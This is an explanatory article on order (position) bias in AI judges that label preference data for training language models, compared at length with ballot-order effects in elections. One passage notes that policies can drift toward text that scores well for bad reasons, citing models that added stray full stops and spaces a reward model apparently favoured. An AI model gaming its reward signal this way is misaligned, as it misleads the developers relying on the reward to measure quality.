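# How Small Order Effects in AI Preference Labels Could Compound Through Training

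## How comparison labels train a model, and what an order effect is

An order effect is a change in a choice caused only by the order in which the options appear. In elections, for example, a candidate can win more votes when listed first on the ballot than when listed further down. Similarly, when a language model compares two texts, swapping their order sometimes changes its verdict. AI developers use large numbers of these verdicts to train other language models, so order effects can get into the training data. How much they then affect the trained models depends on how the training works.

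### From a prompt to a comparison label

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. It can then continue a document but is not especially good at answering questions, so developers train it further on example answers and then on preferences between answers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two possible replies to a user who asks how to sleep better. One is a single sentence of advice about bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other is a formatted plan with headings, a numbered list and a closing rule of thumb. Choosing between these two is easier than writing the ideal reply from scratch, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give this as a main reason why developers collect comparisons. A comparison label records which of two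 responses was preferred for a given prompt.

At first people made these choices, which gave the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model acts as the judge, reading the prompt and both responses and picking the better one. The method's name comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on "Constitutional AI", in which a model was given a prompt, some written principles and two responses labeled (A) and (B), and chose between them. Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, now a much longer document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having a crucial role in training. Much of the appeal of AI labels is their price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent.

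In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google collected preference labels from an AI judge and trained models on them. The judge's prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text in question with two candidate responses, and finally an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one. A result of 0.6 and 0.4 is a soft label, meaning that response 1 is better, with 60% confidence. Other developers have the judge explain its reasoning and then name a winner, which yields a plain win or loss.

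On a summarisation task, AI labels worked about as well as human labels. Human raters preferred the model that Lee and colleagues trained on AI labels to its starting model 71% of the time. The figure for human labels was 73%, and the two trained models tied when compared directly. Lee and colleagues also warn, though they did not measure this, that biases in the judge could pass into the labels and that a model trained on those labels could amplify the biases further.

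### The reward model and the policy

Even a large set of labels covers a tiny share of the responses that a model might write. Developers therefore train a reward model to extend the labels to new text. It is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r of a response to a given prompt. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams:

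P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number, here the difference between two responses' scores, into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time; a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

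Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each label, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Say the reward model gives the two sleep answers the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance for the winner, and the loss is 0.69. Raising the winner's lead to 1 cuts the loss to 0.31. If the reward model had instead put the loser ahead by 1, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction would be stronger, because unexpected labels change the scores most. A label decided only by the order of the responses changes the scores just as much as one that reflects quality.

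When the same pair has many labels, the pushes in the two directions balance at the gap where the predicted win rate equals the win rate in the labels. That gap is the log-odds of the win rate, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the win rate and the odds p/(1−p) are wins divided by losses. For example, if the formatted answer wins 73% of the time, the gap settles at about 1. The same formula applies to soft labels, with the judge's probability as p.

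The finished reward model then trains the policy, which is the language model that will eventually talk to users. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. Left alone, this process tends to go wrong, since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want and the policy can drift into text that scores well for bad reasons. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained models often added stray full stops and spaces to the ends of summaries, possibly because the reward model happened to score them well. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage:

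maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training maximizes the average reward of the policy's responses y to prompts x, minus β times the distance between the policy π and the reference model π_ref. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to increase reward, including any reward that results from errors in the labels.

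### The order effect as a shift in log-odds

The judge has to read the two responses in some order. Let Δ, the quality gap, be its preference for the response in first place over the other one, in log-odds and with the effect of order taken out. Let κ, the position shift, be what the judge adds for first place alone. Then

P(first shown wins) = σ(Δ + κ)

A positive κ means that the judge favours whatever comes first, and a negative κ means that it favours whatever comes second. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same symbol for this term. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits the same model separately to each judge and traces the model to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. In sport, the term represents home advantage, which helps a team at its own ground whoever the opponent is.

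κ is measured in log-odds. Suppose two responses are equally good (Δ = 0) and the judge picks the first one 55% of the time. The odds are 55/45, or about 1.22, so κ ≈ ln(1.22) ≈ 0.20. If the judge picks the first one 80% of the time, the odds are 4 and κ ≈ 1.39.

The same κ changes the win rate more when the two responses are close in quality. With a κ of 0.20, a clearly better response that would win 90% of the time without any order effect would win 91.7% of the time in first place and 88.0% in second. That is a gap of under four percentage points, compared with ten for two equally good responses. With a κ of 1.39, the better response would win 97.3% of the time in first place and 69.2% in second. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured.

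All this assumes that developers either let the judge's verdicts vary from one call to the next or keep its probabilities as soft labels, but many do neither. Lambert describes the common practice of setting the judge's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that it returns its likeliest verdict every time. Under the model, this creates a sharp threshold. A κ of 0.20 makes no difference to a pair whose quality gap is larger than 0.20 in either direction, but in every closer pair the response shown first wins. Swapping the responses makes the other one win, so the pair produces a contradictory verdict. A shift that would change a close pair's soft label to only 55/45 therefore determines its hard label entirely.

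Judging a pair in both orders separates the position shift κ from the quality gap Δ. If response A wins 60% of its comparisons from first place and 50% from second, its log-odds of winning are 0.41 and 0. Half their sum is Δ and half their difference is κ, so both are 0.20 here. Cai and colleagues show that κ can also be estimated without judging any pair twice. If A comes before B in one comparison, B before C in another, and C before A in a third, the quality gaps cancel and the log-odds that the first response wins add up to 3κ.

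A judge's preference for long answers is harder to separate from quality than a preference for one position, because a response has the same length in either position. Xu and colleagues proved that no number of ordinary comparisons can separate a length preference from real quality without further information, such as how the judge treats short and long versions of the same content. Position bias is therefore unusually easy to deal with, provided that someone varies the order and records it.

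A single κ per judge is still a simplification. Earlier studies reviewed by Cai and colleagues found that sensitivity to order changes with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Judges also differ in both the direction and the size of their order effects. Among three inexpensive models that Xu and colleagues tested, κ ranged from −1.30 to +1.08.

### Ballots and labels

Research on elections is much older than research on AI judges, and most of its vocabulary carries over.

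| Election | Comparison label |
|---|---|
| Voter | One call to the AI judge |
| Candidate | Response |
| Ballot paper | The judge's prompt, with both responses in it |
| Extra vote share from the top of the list | Extra win rate from first place |
| Rotating the names between ballots | Swapping the two responses |

The comparison with ballots is weak in two places, and both make order effects more worrying for labels. First, a favourable ballot position affects only the count in that election, whereas a comparison label changes a reward model that will score responses nobody has labelled. The reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, was trained on labels from 33,000 prompts. The policy then wrote new responses to about 31,000 prompts for the reward model to score. In larger runs, the new responses number in the millions.

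The comparison with elections is also weak because voters differ. Some arrive with their minds made up, and some may tick the first name they recognise, so an average ballot effect combines many people's habits. With AI labels, one judge usually gives every label, with the same κ each time. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more labels from the same judge reduces the noise but doesn't change κ.

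Labels are easier to handle than votes in one respect. A developer can call the judge a second time with the responses in reverse order and no memory of its first answer, whereas nobody can rerun an election with the names reversed and voters who don't remember their first vote.

### Which models receive position as an input

A standard reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. In training, it scores the winner and the loser in separate passes, and the loss compares the two scores. Its input does not include which response the judge read first, and the usual label, which consists of the prompt, the winner and the loser, does not record this either. A reward model of this kind therefore cannot have an order effect of its own. The judge's order effect can still influence its scores, but only through features of the responses themselves, such as the headings, lists and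 length of the two sleep answers.

Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labels. It doesn't use a response's position in the comparison either, because it computes the probability of each response separately.

A pairwise judge reads both responses together, so their order is part of its input. The difference can be hard to spot because the term "reward model" covers both designs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) divides reward models into discriminative ones, which output a bare score, and generative ones, which use a language model's text or token probabilities as a judgement. Some generative models compare responses in pairs and remain sensitive to order after their own training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*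 (2026) reports that one of them, RRM-7B, shifted by 46.2 points on an instruction-following benchmark when the order changed. If a model like that supplies the reward while the policy trains, position can affect every comparison it makes during the run, not just the labels at the start. The training method in that paper randomises the order at this stage for the same reason.

A judge or reward model can favour the first or second response only if it reads both in the same prompt. Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, in which the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 during policy training. Even with only one response in the prompt, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges using a rubric can still be affected by the order of the rubric's options.

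## How much candidates gain from being listed first

In most elections that researchers have studied, being listed first on the ballot gains a candidate between zero and about four percentage points of the vote. The gain is smallest for well-known candidates with party labels and largest for candidates running for offices that few voters follow. Researchers can measure it because some American states and cities vary the order of names by lottery or rotation, so strong and weak candidates are equally likely to be listed first. Much of the evidence comes from California.

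### California's alphabet lottery

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court then struck down both this practice and alphabetical listing in *Gould v. Grubb* because they gave some candidates a built-in advantage. The judges relied partly on a study of ten contests that put the advantage of being listed first at five percentage points or more. Most later estimates are smaller.

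The legislature replaced the old rules with a lottery. Officials seal each letter of the alphabet in an identical capsule, shake the capsules in a container and draw them out one at a time. The order drawn becomes the alphabet for that election, so a candidate called Wilson may come ahead of one called Adams. The draw takes place after the deadline for entering the race, so nobody can decide to run because of a lucky letter.

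For statewide offices such as governor, officials also rotate the names across the state's 80 Assembly districts, which have roughly equal populations and each elect one member of the legislature's lower house. District 1 uses the drawn order. In each later district, the name that was at the top in the previous district moves to the bottom. If five candidates are running, each comes first in 16 districts. Most local contests use the drawn order without rotation, so all their voters see the same list.

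*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) compares each candidate's vote share in the districts where that candidate was listed first with their share in all other districts. It covers 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. Some of the average gains are shown below in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. In a primary, where a party chooses its candidate, the gain is a share of that party's vote.

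| Candidates | Primaries | General elections |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 1.89 (0.32) | 0.05 (0.46) |
| Republican | 2.16 (0.46) | −0.06 (0.53) |
| Green | 3.15 (1.16) | 0.56 (0.17) |
| Libertarian | 6.59 (1.42) | 0.23 (0.02) |
| Nonpartisan | 3.44 (0.78) | 1.95 (0.30) |

In general elections, Democrats and Republicans gained nothing measurable from being listed first. The margin of error is about one point either way, so a small gain is possible. In primaries, candidates from both parties gained about two points.

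Minor parties' gains in general elections are small in percentage points, but these parties have few votes to begin with. Suppose that first place lifts a candidate from 2% to 2.23%. That is a shift of 0.11 in log-odds, which would take a candidate with 45% of the vote to 47.8%. Ho and Imai's results rule out a gain that large for the average Democrat or Republican. Order therefore affects minor-party votes more than major-party votes, even after allowing for the different starting points.

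Ho and Imai point out that California has only one nonpartisan statewide office, the Superintendent of Public Instruction, who oversees the state's schools. Candidates for this post may gain more from being listed first because the ballot shows no party labels, because few people follow the contest, or both, and the nonpartisan figures can't separate these explanations.

### The disputed nine points for George W. Bush

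The near-zero result for major parties contradicted a well-known finding about the 2000 presidential election. In 2003, Jon Krosnick, Joanne Miller and Michael Tichy reported that George W. Bush's share of the California vote was 9.45 points higher in districts that listed him first than in those that listed him last. They concluded that name order mattered even in a hotly contested presidential race.

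Seven candidates were on the ballot, so Bush came first in every seventh district. Applying the rotation rule to that year's alphabet puts him fifth in District 1, first in every seventh district from 5 to 75, and last in every seventh district from 6 to 76. The nine-point figure compares these two groups of eleven districts and leaves out the other 58. California numbers its districts from north to south, and its coast votes more Democratic than its interior. The lottery was fair, but a single draw decided which eleven districts listed Bush first, and those could easily differ politically from the eleven that listed him last.

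Ho and Imai found that the districts did differ. The percentage of voters registered as Republicans showed almost the same decline as Bush's vote share, from the districts where he was listed first to those where he was listed last. People had registered before the election, so ballot order could not have affected registration. Across districts, Republican registration and Bush's vote share had a correlation of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

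When first place is compared with all other places, which uses all 80 districts, Bush's gain falls to 0.97 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Al Gore's results are also hard to reconcile with a large first-place advantage. His share was 4.47 points lower in the districts that listed him first than in those that listed him last. This is the opposite of what would happen if voters favoured the top name, but it could result from an uneven spread of Democrats across the districts.

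The 2003 analysis also had statistical problems unrelated to geography. Krosnick and his co-authors tested each of the seven candidates separately. If each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. They also measured Bush's gain as the difference between first and last place, but apparently judged its significance from a straight line fitted through all seven places. With Ho and Imai's corrections, only Howard Phillips and John Hagelin still had statistically significant gains. Each received about 0.1% of the vote and gained less than 0.1 percentage points.

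Bush may still have gained from his ballot position, but one election provides only one draw, which is too little to detect a gain of about a point. Ho and Imai combined many elections, each with its own draw, so that accidental matches between position and geography would tend to cancel out.

Pasek and colleagues later returned to California's general elections in *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, examining 402 candidates in 76 statewide contests. They found that candidates gained slightly from being listed first, whichever statistical method they used. This is compatible with Ho and Imai's figures, given the margin of error.

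Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005) were more sceptical in *How Much is Enough?*, a paper from the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project. They studied the eight statewide contests of November 1998, using results from census tracts (small areas within each assembly district) and adjusting for party registration, ideology and some demographic differences. Last place helped candidates as often as first place did, and significant losses were more common than significant gains. For example, they estimated that the Democrat running for lieutenant governor gained 2.6 points from being listed first and 2.2 points from being listed last, compared with being listed in the middle.

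One election is again a weak basis for a general conclusion. All the census tracts in an assembly district share one order of names, and a single draw fixed the order for the whole state, so thousands of tracts provide much less evidence than thousands of independent draws would. Ho and Imai warn that standard methods understate the uncertainty in such data. The Democrat's similar gains from opposite ends of the ballot may partly reflect political differences that the adjustments missed.

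Two of the three authors had also worked for the city of Compton in a lawsuit over ballot order. After Compton's 2001 mayoral election, a trial judge ruled that the city had used the wrong alphabet to order the candidates. The judge moved votes from the winner to the losing mayor and reinstated the mayor, but an appeals court reversed the decision. Alvarez and colleagues argue that the evidence justifies rotating candidates' names if a legislature wants to, but doesn't justify a court reassigning votes.

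### Estimates from other elections

New York City avoids most of California's geographic problem by rotating names between much smaller areas. *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen, 2004) examines the city's 1998 Democratic primary, which covered 79 contests and 5,616 precincts with about 80 voters each. Neighbouring precincts had different ballots, so no large neighbourhood saw only one order.

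Koppell and Steen added up the votes for each position on the ballot, regardless of which candidate held it. The contest for governor had four candidates, so each position should have received 25% if order had no effect. The first position received 27.3%. Its advantage over an equal share was between 1.6 and 2.3 points in the four statewide contests, and the median was 3.6 points in the 75 local ones. The first position did better than any other in 71 of the 79 contests. Results for individual local contests varied from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 11.4, because many had only a few thousand voters.

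Each Texas county holds its own lottery for ballot order, so a single contest has many independent draws, whereas a California contest has only one. In *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge*, Grant (2016) studied the 24 statewide contests in the 2014 Democratic and Republican primaries and runoffs, and found large effects in all but a few prominent ones. For judges and other less visible offices, moving from last place to first raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten percentage points.

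The largest samples are from local elections in California, which are nonpartisan. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) analysed about 23,000 contests with more than 85,000 candidates and found an average gain of 1.51 points. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used largely the same election records and found a gain of 1.3 to 1.5 points in about 29,000 contests. Names do not rotate between districts in most of these contests, so both papers compared different candidates instead of following the same candidate between districts. This was possible because every election date has a new draw for ballot order.

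Even when a fair lottery sets the ballot order, comparing the average vote share of first-listed candidates with that of all other candidates can be very misleading. Freeder and colleagues report that first-listed candidates received 33% of the vote on average, while the others received 22.9%. Most of that ten-point difference arises because contests have different numbers of candidates. A ten-candidate contest adds one person to the first group and nine to the second, nearly all of them with small shares, so large contests lower the second group's average more. Comparing only contests of the same size reduces the difference to about 1.5 points.

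| Study | Elections | How the order varies | What first place is compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Imai | 80 statewide races, California | One lottery, then rotation by district | All other places | About 0 for major parties in general elections, about 2 in primaries |
| Koppell and Steen | 79 primary contests, New York City | Rotation by precinct | An equal share | About 2 statewide, median 3.6 locally |
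| Grant | 24 primary and runoff contests, Texas | A lottery in each county | Last place | Nearly 10 for less visible offices |
| Firoozi and Carney | 23,000 local contests, California | A lottery for each election date | All other places | 1.5 |
| Freeder and colleagues | 29,000 local contests, California | A lottery for each election date | All other places | 1.3 to 1.5 |

The gains in the last column are not directly comparable because they are measured against different baselines. In New York's primary for governor, for example, candidates received 27.3% of the vote when listed first, 24.0% when second, 23.5% when third and 25.3% when fourth. The gain from being listed first was therefore 2.3 percentage points over an equal share, 3.0 over the average of the other places, and 2.0 over last place.

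In a contest with two candidates, the gain from being listed first is twice as large when measured against second place as when measured against an equal share. If the first candidate gets 53.6%, 3.6 points above an equal share, the second gets 46.4%, so moving from second to first is worth 7.2 points. This conversion brings Koppell and Steen's local results much closer to Grant's than they appear in the table. In the model used for AI judges, a 53.6% share corresponds to a position shift κ of about 0.14, far smaller than the largest shifts that Xu and colleagues measured.

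Party labels do not always remove the effect, either. Some states give first place on the general election ballot to the party that won an earlier election. According to the MIT Election Lab, Grant later studied nearly five decades of Wyoming elections and found that such a rule raised the favoured candidate's vote share by two points or more. Ho and Imai's near-zero figures may therefore not apply to every state.

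### How often the order changes the winner

A gain of two points can decide only a close contest. Koppell and Steen found that the first-place advantage was larger than the winner's margin in seven of the 79 New York contests. One was a US House primary in which Anthony Weiner beat Melinda Katz by 1.1 points, fewer than 500 votes. Katz beat Weiner by 3,575 votes to 3,282 on the ballots that listed her first. Without rotation, she would probably have won if she had drawn the top place.

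Ho and Imai applied a similar test to 59 California primaries. They concluded that in seven of them (12%), the runner-up's gain from being listed first might have exceeded the winner's margin. They counted contests where this was possible within the margin of error, so 12% is an upper estimate. The caption to their chart of these contests gives a lower count of four.

Even a gain that clearly exceeds the winning margin does not mean that ballot order changed the result. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) illustrates this with Amy King and Andrew Leigh's study of Australian elections. The estimated gain from being listed first was larger than the winning margin in 40 of the study's 595 races, but the winner had been listed first in only five of those 40.

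Meredith and Salant therefore counted winners directly, in 7,846 contests for California city councils, school boards and community college boards. Many of these contests fill several seats, which raises each candidate's chance of winning. By chance alone, first-listed candidates should have won 50.3% of the time, but they won 55.1%, so being first turned roughly one in ten of their expected losses into a win. In contests with two candidates and one seat, the first-listed candidate won 53.1% of the time. Most of the extra wins came from candidates in the middle of the list, who won 2.5 percentage points less often than expected.

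Freeder and colleagues also found that candidates listed first were about five points more likely to win, although they gained only about 1.5 points in vote share. A few extra votes can change the winner of a close contest, much as a small position shift can reverse an AI judge's hard label.

Some effects of ballot order last beyond election day. Firoozi and Carney found that when an incumbent happened to be listed first, the local government asked voters to approve slightly fewer tax and bond measures over the next four years. They attribute this to the re-election of experienced officials who put fewer such measures to a vote. The evidence is thin, since several of the estimates are barely distinguishable from zero. Voters can also correct mistakes at the next election. Meredith and Salant found that winners who had been listed first were more likely to lose the next time, as one would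 expect if the order had helped some weaker candidates to win.

### Why it matters what voters know

The usual explanations for ballot order effects start from the effort of choosing. In Ho and Imai's account, considering each additional candidate takes effort, so voters read down the list and stop when going further no longer seems worth it. A single vote almost never decides an election, so the benefit of reading on is small, and some people will stop early.

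Koppell and Steen use satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A voter who feels obliged to choose but knows nothing about the candidates may take the first name because no reason against it comes to mind. When someone reads the options aloud, as in a telephone poll, the theory predicts that the last option has the advantage because it is the freshest in memory.

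On either account, information should weaken the effect. Voters who have already chosen a candidate look for the name, and a party label can guide people who know nothing else about the contest. This fits the difference between general elections and primaries, because every candidate in a Democratic primary is a Democrat, so the label cannot help voters choose. The comparison is imperfect because primaries also tend to have more candidates.

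Firoozi and Carney provide more detailed evidence from California's local elections, where no office has party labels. They found practically no gain in elections for mayor. On average, candidates listed first gained 0.9 points in county contests, 1.2 in city contests and 2.0 in special districts, the small public bodies that provide services such as water. The gain reached about four points for public finance officers and school superintendents. It was smaller for offices that drew more public interest, as measured by Google searches. They estimated a gain of 2.3 points for the least-searched office and a loss of 0.2 for the most-searched one.

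Being listed first may help more in presidential years, when more people vote and many of them come for the presidential contest and know little about the local ones. Pasek and colleagues found larger effects in years with high turnout. In the local elections that Freeder and colleagues studied, the gain was 1.1 points when no national election was held the same day, 1.4 alongside midterm elections and 1.5 alongside presidential ones. But the difference between 1.1 and 1.5 could be due to chance. Meredith and Salant found that the advantage in winning seats was about the same whether or not the contest coincided with a statewide general election.

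Some results don't fit the simple explanation that voters read from the top and stop early. On lists of five or more names, Firoozi and Carney found a last-place bonus of about 0.6 points, compared with a first-place bonus of 1.4. They found no last-place bonus on lists of three or four. Ho and Imai saw little sign of one in statewide elections. Their account rules it out, since voters who reach the end of the list have already considered everyone else.

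Meredith and Salant tested satisficing with contests that fill several seats. Suppose a city is electing three council members and each voter has three votes. If voters read down the list and vote for every acceptable candidate until they run out of votes, the first and second candidates should do equally well, and any drop should come after the third name. Instead, candidates listed second were about seven points less likely to win than candidates listed first, and there was no extra drop where votes would start to run out. As long as voters know how many votes they have, settling for the first acceptable names can't be the whole explanation.

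### Some candidates gain more than others

The average gain was 1.5 points, but it varied widely between candidates. Firoozi and Carney found that incumbents gained 2.9 points from being listed first, while other candidates gained 0.9. California ballots also show each candidate's occupation, and candidates with relevant experience gained more too. Educators who ran for school board or school superintendent gained 3.0 points, compared with 1.7 for their rivals. City council candidates who already worked for the city gained 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for others. The pattern held in contests without an incumbent, although those estimates are less precise.

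Candidates who gave less informative occupations (business person, lawyer or retired) gained less than a point from being listed first. Firoozi and Carney conclude that many voters read down the list until they find someone who looks qualified.

Part of the difference between incumbents and challengers could come from measuring the gain in percentage points. Suppose an incumbent would get 35% of the vote without any order effect and a challenger 15%, and first place adds 0.1 to the log-odds of both. The incumbent then gains 2.3 points and the challenger 1.3, although order has influenced them equally. The incumbent's gain is less than twice the challenger's, so a threefold difference suggests that first place does help incumbents more. Meredith and Salant also found that stronger candidates benefited more from being first.

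A fair lottery gives incumbents and challengers the same chance of being listed first, but incumbents still gain about three times as many points as challengers from that position.

The gain also varies with candidates' gender and ethnicity, though less consistently. Both 2025 studies inferred these characteristics from candidates' names. Firoozi and Carney found a gain of 1.9 points for Hispanic candidates and 1.4 for others. Among non-incumbents, Freeder and colleagues found gains of 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones. They found no clear ethnic differences among incumbents, whose names voters are more likely to know.

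The studies differ on whether women gain more than men from being listed first. Firoozi and Carney estimated that women gained about half a point more, a statistically significant difference. Freeder and colleagues found a gap of 0.2 points (1.5 for women and 1.3 for men), which was not significant. The two teams used much of the same data, but Freeder and colleagues left out incumbents for this comparison, and the teams made different statistical adjustments. The two estimates are only about 0.3 points apart, and the standard error of Firoozi and Carney's is nearly 0.2, so the disagreement is small. If women do gain more, the difference is probably half a point or less.

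The two teams also explain the ethnic gap differently. Firoozi and Carney argue that poorly informed voters use names to find candidates who resemble them or belong to under-represented groups. Freeder and colleagues emphasise that non-white candidates tend to have less money and may get less press coverage, so a prominent place on the ballot may do more to bring them to voters' attention.

County-level results give some support to both explanations. In the most Republican quarter of counties, non-white candidates gained about 3 points from being listed first and white candidates gained about 1, while the gap was negligible in the most Democratic quarter. Freeder and colleagues suggest that being listed first may help non-white candidates overcome voters' assumptions about their politics, or that these candidates already have so much support in Democratic areas that they have little more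 to gain. The gap was also large in counties with many Hispanic residents, as one would expect if some voters were looking for candidates like themselves. Freeder and colleagues describe these county comparisons as exploratory, and election results alone cannot show why voters chose a particular name.

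## How strongly AI judges respond to order

AI judges can respond to order much more strongly than voters. Given two equally good responses, some capable models pick the first about four times in five, and others nearly always pick the second. A few have almost no preference for either position. The effect also changes with the task and the prompt, so a result from one test may not hold for the same model in another.

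### Measuring the effect with swapped pairs

Researchers test a judge for order effects by having it compare each pair of responses in both orders. Its verdicts contradict each other if it picks the response shown first both times, or the one shown second both times. When the prompt allows ties, the judge may also pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other.

The simplest summary is the contradiction rate, the percentage of pairs with contradictory verdicts, but it mixes order effects with random inconsistency. If a judge with no position shift chooses at random on each call between two equally good responses, half of all pairs produce a contradiction. If the judge instead has a κ of 0.20 and picks the first response 55% of the time, the contradiction rate rises only to 50.5%. The order effect appears in the direction of the contradictions, because 60% of them now favour first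 place instead of 50%.

Repeating a comparison without swapping the responses shows how much of the inconsistency is random. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, reports that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with itself on 83–87% of comparisons when it judged the same videos three times in the same order. Although the judge was fairly consistent, changing the order greatly shifted the win rates of AI-edited videos.

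The contradiction rate also depends on which pairs the researchers choose. For a judge with a κ of 1.36, the model predicts contradictions in 68% of equally good pairs but only 7% of pairs where the better response would win 98% of the time without an order effect. Rates from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. They are more useful within one test set. Among the 21 judges that Cai and colleagues tested in both orders, those with larger position shifts generally changed more of their verdicts.

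Splitting the contradictions by direction gives a quick estimate of κ that does not depend on the quality of the responses. Let F be the number of pairs in which the judge picked the first response both times, and S the number in which it picked the second both times. Under the model from the first section, their ratio should be close to

P(first twice) / P(second twice) = [σ(κ + Δ) · σ(κ − Δ)] / [σ(−κ − Δ) · σ(−κ + Δ)] = e^(2κ)

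so κ ≈ ½ ln(F / S)

The quality gap Δ cancels because the better response is first in one order and second in the other. If 60 contradictions favour the first position and 40 favour the second, κ is about 0.20.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this method that handles pairs judged more than twice. It leaves out pairs for which the judge always chose the same response, since these contain no information about κ when the quality gap can take any value. It also corrects for judges that always pick the same position, whose κ would otherwise be infinite.

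### Fifteen judges on the same test

Xu and colleagues measured κ for fifteen judges. They controlled the quality of each answer to a factual question by assembling it from true and false statements, and they padded some answers, regardless of quality, with empty elaboration that sounded authoritative. Each pool contained 30 answers, five of them entirely correct. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, giving 870 verdicts per pool. The researchers then jointly estimated the quality of each answer, the judge's preference for elaboration, and its position shift.

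| Judge | Pools | κ | First wins between equals | Correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | −2.40 | 8% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | −1.30 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | −0.84 | 30% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | −0.31 | 42% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | −0.08 | 48% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | +0.01 | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | +0.05 | 51% | 93% |
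| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.32 | 58% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +0.35 | 59% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.95 | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.08 | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +1.18 | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +1.36 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +1.42 | 81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | +1.74 | 85% | 12% |

The win rates in the fourth column are σ(κ), calculated from the fitted shifts. When two answers are equally good, Claude Opus 4.8 picks the first about 80% of the time, GPT-5.1 72%, and DeepSeek-chat 8%. Xu and colleagues stored one verdict for each ordered pair, so these percentages describe verdicts across many different pairs. They do not measure how often a judge would change its verdict if it saw the same prompt again.

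The last column shows how many of the five correct answers ranked in the top five without any correction for bias. For seven judges, all five did. Four of these judges (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) strongly preferred the answer in first position.

A judge can have a large position shift and still get a perfect score because the test showed each pair of answers equally often in both orders, so no answer gained more from its position than any other. Many quality gaps were probably also too large for position to overturn. The perfect scores therefore do not show that these judges would produce reliable labels if a developer asked for each verdict only once.

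The samples for the strongest judges are small. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged one pool each, and GPT-5.1 judged three. One pool provides 870 verdicts, but all on the same 30 answers. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusions about frontier judges to the models and prompt they tested.

### Results for other judges

In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues reanalysed about 36,000 existing verdicts by 18 judges on 990 questions. They report each judge's order preference as D, which is how often it would pick the first of two equally good responses minus how often it would pick the second. D runs from −1 (always second) to +1 (always first) and equals tanh(κ/2).

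Fifteen of the 18 judges favoured the response shown first. For GLM-4.5-Air, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, D was above 0.9, so each would pick the first of two equal responses at least 95% of the time. On swapped pairs, the DeepSeek model chose the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts, so they contained almost no information about quality. Llama-4-Scout favoured the second response most strongly, with a D of −0.71, and would pick the first of two equal responses only 14% of the time. Other models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 59% and Kimi K2 Thinking at 56%, were closer to neutral.

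Accounting for position also helped most when Liu and colleagues tried to predict verdicts on new questions. Across four datasets, giving each judge its own position shift cut log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 14–23%. On the 990 questions, allowing for response length or for a judge's preference for its own model family made almost no difference.

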